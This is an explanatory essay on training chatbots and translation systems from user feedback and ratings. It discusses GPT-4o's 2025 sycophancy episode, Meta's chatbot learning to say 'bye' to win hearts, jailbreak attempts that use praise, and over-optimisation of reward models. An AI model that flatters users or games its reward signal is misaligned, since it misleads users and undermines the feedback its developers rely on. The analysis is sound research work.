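Chatbot companies have far more feedback than eBay had, but a much less definite idea of what counts as a correct answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI saw that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

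OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the GPT‑4o update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

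It isn't clear how much the thumbs signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Neither statement gives results for removing only the thumbs signal.

User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group using the new version with those of other users. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But if people reward agreeable answers, a test that measures their approval will favour a model that has learned to agree with them. Including more users would have measured this preference more precisely without removing its effect on the result.

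Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, the company's written standards for behaviour, which discourages sycophancy. But their complaints were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' feedback instead and later called this the wrong decision. This is weak evidence in favour of experts unless we know how often the same testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine.

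Many users objected once the update was public, but others like this sort of behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns*, a 2026 analysis of how users discuss ChatGPT's sycophancy, found that about 10% of discussions were positive about it or related behaviours. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a flattering answer may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed it, but the developer is wrong to treat enjoyment as a measure of whether the answer was good.

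### Hearts on Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Meta with more detailed results. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart. The researchers call this implicit feedback, although users give it deliberately. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

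The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict whether a response would get a heart. They increased the share of responses with hearts to 10%, since a model that always predicted "no heart" would otherwise be right 99.9% of the time. They treated every response without a heart as a negative example, whether the user had disliked it or moved on.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.12 for eBay's star ratings, because Meta's compares averages over thousands of responses, where random errors largely cancel out, while eBay's concerns individual titles.

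The researchers then trained two new versions of a chatbot on a combination of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied. They tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
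| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The evidence for the smaller increase is weak. Its *p*-value is 0.034, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to each version and one user may send many prompts.

Saying "bye" is an example of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to raise its score without doing the task better. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Users left the heart because the conversation had gone well, but the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. In another, the aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn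 to someone typing gibberish. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies did not get longer. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual responses, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. The researchers tried to filter out this bias against safety, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety score to counteract it.

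Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. This worry is reasonable, and it applies to the drop in helpfulness, which was measured with a model of those annotators' preferences. But people who give hearts to one message in a thousand may not represent ordinary users either.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. A share of messages with hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But the live test raised that share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase that small would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

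### Feedback inside the conversation

A developer can learn more from a reply such as "Could you label the y-axis?" than from a heart or a thumbs-down, because the reply shows what was missing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such replies in two public collections of chatbot conversations: LMSYS, where people mostly came to test and compare models, and WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks and agreed to share their logs. They labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations and found that more than half contained feedback. Praise was rare. Most of the feedback was negative, with users rephrasing their request, pointing out a problem, or asking for something the answer had left out.

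Using a language model to find this feedback introduces errors of its own. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the same conversations, it found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

The praise was also of limited use. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and in both collections they were slightly more toxic. The researchers read these prompts and found users praising the chatbot for complying with inappropriate requests. Some were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it. A developer who trained on praised answers without filtering them would be helping these users get around the rules.

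Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace the ones users had criticised, either from scratch or with the criticism in view. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen messages. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores for training on WildChat, where higher is better:

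| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To criticised messages, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To criticised messages, using the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the criticism improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones, where Vicuna's WildBench score fell below its starting point. Mistral improved a great deal whichever answers it trained on because, as on eBay, most of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model.

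The researchers suggest that people who write short, vague requests benefit from a model that guesses what they left unsaid, while WildBench requests are already specific, so the model should follow them closely. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have graded the answers badly.

### Do automatic judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the grading is at fault. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, insert an error into each, in four different ways. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without feedback explaining how to fix them.

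Feedback raised the share of errors that the larger model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the smaller model's share from 42.7% to 77.9%. Less specific feedback also helped, though not as much. Telling the models only that there was a problem, which is about as much information as a thumbs-down contains, raised their success rates by about 3 and 10 percentage points.

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error, and used a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time for the larger model but 80.9% of the time for the smaller one, probably because it could detect the smaller model's errors without help. The judge seemed to have trouble with the same errors that the larger model couldn't fix without feedback, and improvements in style influenced its choices. In these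 cases, someone who knew the answer was wrong had information that the judge lacked.

This part of the study is convincing because the researchers knew what the errors were. However, the feedback came from a language model that also knew the errors, so it was better informed than most users' feedback would be. The study also tested only whether models could revise an answer, not whether training on the feedback would improve them.

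The results for real conversations are less certain. Feedback increased the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A problem counted as resolved if a model judged that the revision had addressed the user's complaint. An answer written with the complaint in view has an obvious advantage on this test, and it would also pass if the user was mistaken and the model gave in. Human annotators' agreement with these automatic decisions was low, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. When only the version with feedback resolved the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% and 54% of the time for the larger and smaller models respectively, with ties counted as failures.

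Some feedback adds a preference rather than correcting an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this exchange to make every pasta recipe vegan would annoy most people. When the researchers used a model to select feedback that should apply to everyone with the same question, it kept only 47.9%. This may help explain why, in the earlier study, answers that used the criticism scored higher only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, compared with 48% when it was also given the criticism.

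Two other projects give more reason for optimism about training on conversations. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on real users' reactions performs as well as or better than conventional reward models. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that uses the user's next message directly, without first sorting it into praise or criticism. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second message contains no information about the email, so the method barely changes the model.

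### Who responds, and to what

Different kinds of feedback come from different people and encourage different shortcuts. The last column below includes both what researchers observed and what could plausibly happen.

| Feedback | Who responds | What they react to | What a model may exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: stars, thumbs, hearts | The few who bother | Tone, mood, the product, sometimes quality | Flattery, cheerful goodbyes |
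| Implicit: clicks, searches, copying | People using the product for a task | Whether the result is useful, but also pictures or layout | Surface features, such as repeated search words |
| In conversation: corrections, praise, new requests | People who continue the conversation | A specific fault, or something they forgot to mention | Giving in to mistaken users, accepting harmful requests |

Missing responses are a problem for any signal that users can ignore. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as the result of two things: the user liked it, and the user took the step of copying it. In symbols,

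$$P(\text{copy}) = P(\text{liked}) \times P(\text{acts}\mid\text{liked})$$

Suppose people like 60% of a chatbot's answers both to factual questions and to requests for computer code, but copy half of the code they like and only one in twenty of the factual answers they like. The copy rates would be 30% for code and 3% for facts. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would rate the code as ten times as likely to be good. Hearts could cause the same error, because people mostly give them in friendly conversations. A developer could correct for this by dividing each rate by the probability that a satisfied user copies an answer or gives it a heart, but that probability is hard to estimate because satisfied users who do nothing look just like dissatisfied ones.

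Users who don't rate answers still move their mouse and eyes as they read, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses these movements as feedback. However, its reward model can't score an answer without these recordings, so developers have to show real users new answers in every round of training. This loses a major advantage of ordinary reward models, which can score millions of answers that nobody has read.

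### Screening careless users

Another approach is to keep feedback only from people who seem to be paying attention. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users know their own questions better than hired annotators, but have no incentive to choose carefully. Companies also can't easily use test questions to check whether users are paying attention, because users decide what to ask.

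Their solution is to generate the two answers with models of different strength. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model half the time. If μ is the probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

$$P(\text{chooses stronger model}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)$$

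If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would do so in about 27. Chance often shifts these counts by three or four, so 50 comparisons distinguish the two users fairly well but not perfectly. The method also needs a separate estimate of μ, because a careful user comparing two similar models and a careless user comparing two very different models could both choose the stronger model 60% of the time.

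Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each. They estimated each user's attentiveness, discarded the 20% with the lowest estimates, and trained a model on the remaining users' preferences. On prompts from one dataset, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 63% without screening. Screening raised the win rate by one to six percentage points in the other main tests. When users compared two answers from the same model, screening did not change the win rate, because attentive and careless users were indistinguishable.

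The users were simulated. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the only mistakes came from choosing at random. Real users may also differ in what they want or know. A doctor who recognises bad medical advice from the stronger model would lose credit for choosing the other answer. If the stronger model also flatters more, users who always choose flattery will look the most attentive.

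## Do non-experts judge more reliably when they score or when they compare?

Comparing seems easier than scoring because a rater who gives a translation 3 out of 5 needs a stable idea of what a 3 means, while a rater who compares two translations only has to notice which is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a theory of such comparisons in 1927, and researchers often assume that people compare more consistently than they score. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this assumption in their experiment with TED talks. They suspected that unreliable ratings had caused the failure at eBay, and they wanted to know how to collect more reliable ones and whether these would improve the trained system.

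### Two groups of students, one set of translations

For each of 400 German sentences, the researchers paired a translation from the general system with one from a version adapted to TED talks. They picked sentences whose two translations were about equally long but differed widely in overlap with a reference translation. This probably helped the students who compared, since random pairs would have included more near-identical translations.

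The sixteen student raters scored the 800 translations in shuffled order, and the fourteen who compared the 400 pairs could choose "no preference". None of them saw a reference, because a real user wouldn't have one. The instructions were two or three sentences long and gave no advice on how to weigh different kinds of error. Each group judged a quarter of its material twice.

Agreement was low in both groups. The values are Krippendorff's alpha:

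| | Between students | With own earlier judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised for each student | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairs | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The students who compared pairs were more consistent with themselves on average, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16). With only 30 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

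### Harsh and lenient raters

Standardising removes differences in how people use the scale. For each rater, the researchers subtract the average of all that person's ratings and divide by their standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a harsh rater and a lenient rater score the same four translations. The harsh rater's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lenient rater's have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

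| Translation | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Harsh, standardised | Lenient, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The two raters agree completely about which translations are better, but alpha is −0.3 for their raw ratings, which is worse than chance, and 1 after standardising. Standardising matters most when different people rate different items. If only the lenient rater had seen B and only the harsh rater had seen C, B would have scored 4 and C 3, although both raters think C is better.

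Standardising can also remove real differences. A rater who happened to get only good translations would end up with the same average as one who got only bad ones. Standardising also needs a fair number of ratings from each person, so it couldn't correct the rating of an eBay visitor who rated a single title. It can't resolve disagreements about what matters either, such as when one rater cares about grammar and another about missing information.

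Harshness doesn't affect pairwise choices, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can still pick the same winner. It is therefore fairer to compare the pairwise result (0.24) with the standardised ratings (0.28), and that difference was not significant.

### Why comparing didn't produce more agreement

The students found comparing slightly easier than rating. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), comparing averaged 5.7 and rating 4.8. Those who rated had trouble weighing different types of error and scoring long sentences with few but serious errors. Those who compared had trouble when the two translations were similar, or similarly bad.

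One of the passages that raters disagreed on most has two German sentences. The system translated the first as "Find out how you would survive" and left out the second, which is about players who kept the habits they had learned in a game. The English is flawless but half the content is missing, so the score depends on how heavily a rater penalizes the omission.

People can also disagree about a pair because the two translations are close in quality. The students split eight to six on a pair that differed only in whether a set of plans offered "the people something between two to 59 different funds" or "people anything between two to 59 different funds". Careful experts might split the same way. Such a pair lowers agreement without doing much harm to training, since a nearly even vote correctly indicates that the translations are about equally good. But it doesn't show whether both are excellent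 or both are terrible, which two ratings would.

### From judgements to a better translation system

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the ratings and another, using the Bradley–Terry formula, on the preferences. They tested both on 1,314 translations that no student had judged, correlating the predicted scores with the translation edit rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. Good translations need few edits, so a useful reward model's scores correlate negatively with TER. They then used the reward models to train the translation system, whose BLEU score was 27.0 before this training.

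| Source of the judgements | Correlation with TER: ratings | Correlation with TER: pairs | BLEU: ratings | BLEU: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | −0.22 | −0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Only the most self-consistent students | −0.23 | −0.13 | 28.1 | – |
| Simulated, from reference translations | −0.26 | −0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

The ratings led to a better reward model than the comparisons did, and to a larger gain in translation quality (1.1 points compared with 0.8). Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reliable feedback leads to better reward models and, through them, better translations.

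The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this. The simulated scores came from a formula that measures overlap with a reference, so they contain none of the students' inconsistency, yet they raised BLEU by only another 0.1. Training directly on the 800 judged translations, without a reward model, gave a BLEU of 27.5 whether the scores came from students or from the formula. When the researchers instead used the formula to score every new translation the system produced, BLEU rose to 32.5. Evidently, the small number of judgements and the reward model's difficulty in generalising from them limited the system far more than the students' inconsistency did.

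Ratings also beat pairs in the simulation, where human reliability played no part, so reliability may not explain why ratings did better. One other possible explanation is the number of judgements, since the students who rated scored 800 translations, while those who compared gave preferences for only 400 pairs.

The other explanation is that every preference compared two translations of the same sentence. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, so a reward model could add 10 points to every translation of one sentence and fit the data equally well. The preferences therefore contain no direct information about whether a good translation of one sentence is better than a poor translation of another, but the correlation with TER depends on how the model ranks translations of different sentences. This can also matter in training, because the update compares each score with a running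 average over many sentences. If the reward model scores all translations of one sentence too high, training reinforces the bad ones along with the good.

The simulated preferences were not ideal either, because the researchers computed them from scores between 0 and 1. On that scale, even a perfect translation had only a 0.73 probability of being preferred to a useless one. The researchers think this may have made the simulated preferences less informative than the votes of several students.

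### Keeping only consistent raters

For the middle row of the table, Kreutzer and colleagues used repeated items to filter out students who disagreed too often with their own earlier ratings, which requires no expert or correct answers. For scoring, they dropped students with an alpha below 0.49, which left eight of the sixteen and raised agreement between students from 0.28 to 0.51. For the pairs, a stricter cut-off of 0.66 left five of the fourteen and raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.39.

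BLEU stayed at 28.1, but this doesn't mean that filtering is useless. The reward model learned from each translation's average rating, and averaging had already removed most of the noise. If alpha approximates the correlation between any two raters, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is roughly

$$R_k = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1+(k-1)\,\alpha}$$

For sixteen students with an alpha of 0.28, this gives 0.86. For the eight who passed the filter, whose alpha was 0.51, it gives 0.89. The filter made individual ratings look much more reliable but hardly changed the reliability of the averages. A developer who collects one rating per item would get the full improvement from 0.28 to 0.51 and so have more reason to filter.

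Self-consistency measures reliability, not validity, so a rater who ignores the German and scores only the English can easily pass the test. Raters can also look unreliable because the question has no stable answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. When annotators contradicted themselves about identical answers, the study attributed 57% of the cases to content that gave them no real basis for a preference. In another 32%, several reasonable ways of judging the answer could conflict. Only 9% appeared to come from confusion about the task.

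The alternative is to drop the items that people disagree about, which Kreutzer and colleagues also tried. Keeping at least 70% of the items raised agreement to 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for pairs, so agreement was higher for comparisons once the most contentious items were gone. But such a filter could remove the passage with the missing sentence along with the trivial choice about funds, and the system would then never learn that leaving things out is bad.

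### Do professionals agree more when they compare?

WMT's organisers used five-point scales for fluency and adequacy in 2006, switched to ranking several translations at once in 2007 to improve agreement, adopted scores from 0 to 100 in 2016, and began using MQM in 2021. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether showing two translations together still helps. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and only choosing the better of two.

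The researchers converted everything into a verdict on which translation was better, so these alphas are comparable:

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Asking only for a preference barely improved agreement. The students who compared TED translations also had an alpha of 0.24. The professionals had a harder task, though, because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

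Side-by-side display had a much clearer effect on how evenly the professionals treated the two systems. When both translations contained the same error, they often marked it in one and overlooked it in the other. From Chinese to English, they marked the same words in both translations 27% of the time when they saw them separately and 68% when they saw them together. From English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Separate marking therefore creates false differences between systems, which may be why it produced ties in only 7% of Chinese–English segments, against 19% when translators only stated a preference.

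Collecting preferences costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, and the two methods usually rank the systems in the same order. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the translators marked errors one translation at a time in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024.

Experts in other fields show a larger advantage for comparing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely several rankings agree, was 0.80 for the comparisons and 0.70 for the ratings. Differences in how harshly the experts rated can't explain the gap, because *W* depends only on the order in which each expert ranked the paintings. The experts made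 about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers.

However, the comparisons couldn't replace the ratings, because they ranked the paintings within each category but didn't show whether the best was outstanding or just the best of a weak group. Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to set the scale, and used the comparisons to order the rest.

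High agreement on comparisons can also mean that the choices were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people choosing which of two captions better fitted an image agreed 95% of the time, partly because in many pairs one caption fitted much better than the other.

There is less evidence about people without training. *Assessing spoken-language interpreting* had novice and experienced judges compare 66 interpretations between English and Chinese, and reports that the method was reliable. This doesn't establish that comparing works better than scoring, and the evidence on that is mixed for interpreting. In language teaching, supporters of comparative judgement claim that it lets people outside the profession assess essays. Thwaites and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* that support for this claim comes largely from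 studies of concurrent validity, or how closely the results match those of an established measure. A close match doesn't show whether the judges considered the qualities that teachers care about. If fluent, error-free essays tend to be longer, for instance, a judge who simply preferred the longer essay could also produce results that match the measure.

### Ratings and preferences for chatbot answers

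Chatbot developers mostly collect preferences rather than scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on the same prompts and answers. Paid annotators rated each of two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

The researchers tested their reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to pick the better of two answers:

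| Reward model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

To account for how strongly annotators preferred an answer, they multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3. For example, the penalty for a one-point lead rises from 0.31 to 0.94 if annotators called the chosen answer "much better", so training pushes the reward model harder to widen the gap.

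Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information in it. This supports half of the result from the TED experiment, in that ratings were at least as good as preferences for training a reward model. This was true even on a test made up entirely of comparisons within a prompt, which is the task preference-trained models learn directly. But the gap nearly disappeared once the preference data included how strong each preference was, so the result doesn't show that comparing is a worse way to collect judgements.

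Ratings and comparisons also contained different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But scores from reward models trained on preferences are only meaningful relative to other answers to the same prompt. One such model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which makes it hard to set a threshold for a good answer. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem when training a chatbot by generating four answers to each prompt and judging each one against the other three, so any points that the reward model had wrongly added to all four cancelled out.

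Their annotators did not agree especially well at first, with a kappa of 0.49 for the raw preferences. Kappa rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarded the pairs that were still disputed or had no clear winner. But deleting disagreements makes almost any data look reliable without making the remaining judgements more correct.

### How much better?

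Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a mathematical reason for asking how much better an answer is, not just which answer is better. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but most people would choose the first. They prove that no training method can reliably find the preferred model from win–lose judgements alone, because two people could agree on every comparison and still disagree about which prompts matter most.

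Collecting many votes on each pair doesn't solve this. Nearly everyone will prefer a version that fixes a spelling mistake or removes dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally large. All fourteen students preferred "I gave my usual talk", which shows how obvious the error in the other version was but not how serious it was.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators to compare pairs of answers and say how much they would pay to get the better one, collecting over 25,000 amounts. The annotators thought this took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. In a small test with models that differed on only three prompts, training on the amounts selected the annotator's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. When the researchers trained a full chatbot, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6%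 and 51.1%). Training on amounts did better when answers were weighted by what annotators would pay for them (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse when the answers differed only in style (55.6% against 66.7%). These effects are modest, and the payments were hypothetical, so the annotators had no particular reason to think hard about the amounts.

The format can also affect what people pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found cases where ratings and rankings of the same two answers contradicted each other. People who rated an answer explained what was good about it, while those who ranked two answers talked about the differences, and in one case chose the denser response because the other seemed dull. Averaging more judgements wouldn't reconcile the two groups, because they were applying different standards.

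### Showing translations together but scoring them separately

Annotators can see several translations at once and still give each its own score. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had annotators apply ESA, marking errors and giving an overall score, to several translations of the same document at once. The paper reports that, on English–Japanese translations from 12 models, this took less time and produced less noise than judging one translation at a time. Because the scores are absolute, researchers can rank systems without a statistical model to turn comparisons into scores. WMT seems to be moving the same way, since *Pearmut* (2026) lists the findings of that year's campaign under the title *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

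This design gives raters something to compare with, as the pairs did for the students, but it also records overall quality, which pairs do not. Song and colleagues tested only professional translators, whose agreement did not improve significantly with side-by-side display. They suggest that crowd workers might benefit more.

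## How does noise in judgements pass into the trained model?

Random errors in annotators' judgements mostly weaken the training signal, while errors that annotators share bias the model, and training can then amplify those shared errors.

### Random flips flatten the scores

Suppose a share *p* of informed annotators would prefer output 1 to output 2, but each preference has a probability *e* of ending up the wrong way round in the data. A recorded preference for output 1 is either a real one that stayed as it was or a preference for output 2 that flipped. The share of recorded preferences for output 1 is therefore

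$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q-\tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If a fraction *e* of preferences flip, the better output's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. For example, if nine in ten people prefer "I gave my usual talk" and 30% of preferences flip, only 66% of the recorded preferences favour that sentence. Its lead falls from 40 percentage points to 16.

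The random scatter in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many votes. The number of votes needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The table also shows ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the score gap that best fits the recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Flip rate | Recorded preference for "gave" | Best-fitting score gap | Data needed, compared with no flips |
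|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |

The last column is most accurate for pairs that people find close. It is too optimistic for a clear preference like this one, because nearly unanimous votes vary little until flipped votes add variation.

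The flips don't change which translation the reward model scores higher, but they shrink the gaps between scores, especially the largest ones. At a flip rate of 30%, even a unanimous preference appears as 70% agreement, so no gap can exceed ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Without flips, a preference shared by 99% of people gives a gap of 4.6, and one shared by 90% gives a gap of 2.2. With flips, the gaps are 0.83 and 0.66, so the scores barely distinguish an overwhelming preference from a strong one. A developer could multiply all the scores by a constant to widen the gaps again, but this would also magnify every error in them.

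*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this flattening on HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's public collection of preferences between chatbot answers. The study trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 pairs, after randomly reversing the preference in up to half of them. The average score gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula puts the halfway point at 25% for close pairs and lower for clear ones, so the larger model's gap shrank less than expected. But the formula assumes that the model fits the recorded preferences exactly, which training doesn't guarantee.

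Accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, showed little of the damage at first. With 10% of the preferences reversed, the smaller model picked the preferred answer in unseen pairs only 0.9 percentage points less often. With 50% reversed, it made almost no confident correct predictions, down from 39% of the total, but its confident wrong predictions did not increase. As the formula predicts for random flips, the model becomes unsure of everything rather than learning the opposite of what people want.

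### When more votes make things worse

If three annotators work independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority answer is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Now suppose some items are fluent mistranslations that most annotators accept as correct, so each annotator is right about them only 40% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority is less reliable than any single annotator, and adding more people makes it worse.

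| Annotators per item | Majority right when each is right 70% of the time | Majority right when each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Overall accuracy can hide this. If one item in five is of the difficult kind, a single annotator is right on 64% of all items, a majority of three on 70%, and a majority of 25 on 82%. Someone who checked only this overall figure would conclude that paying for more votes had worked, although the labels for the fluent mistranslations had become much less accurate.

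In the flip formula, annotators who are right 40% of the time have a flip rate of 60%, so 1 − 2*e* is negative and the lead changes sign. Even if every informed person preferred the correct translation, the reward model would learn to score it 0.41 points below the mistranslation. Collecting more preferences from these annotators would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

### How training finds the overrated outputs

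A reward model that overrates a rare kind of output may look nearly perfect on ordinary test data. The error becomes a problem when a developer uses the model to choose or reinforce outputs. A high score can come from real quality or from an error in the reward model, so selecting for high scores selects for both. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, meaning that the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

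The simplest case is best-of-*N* selection, in which a system produces *N* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 2% of a system's translations are fluent mistranslations, and the reward model scores these above everything else. The system then keeps a fluent mistranslation whenever the *N* outputs include one, which becomes more likely as *N* grows, even though the reward model stays the same. The chance is 2% for a single translation, 1 − 0.98⁴ or about 8% for the best of four, 28% for the best of 16, and 73% for the best of 64.

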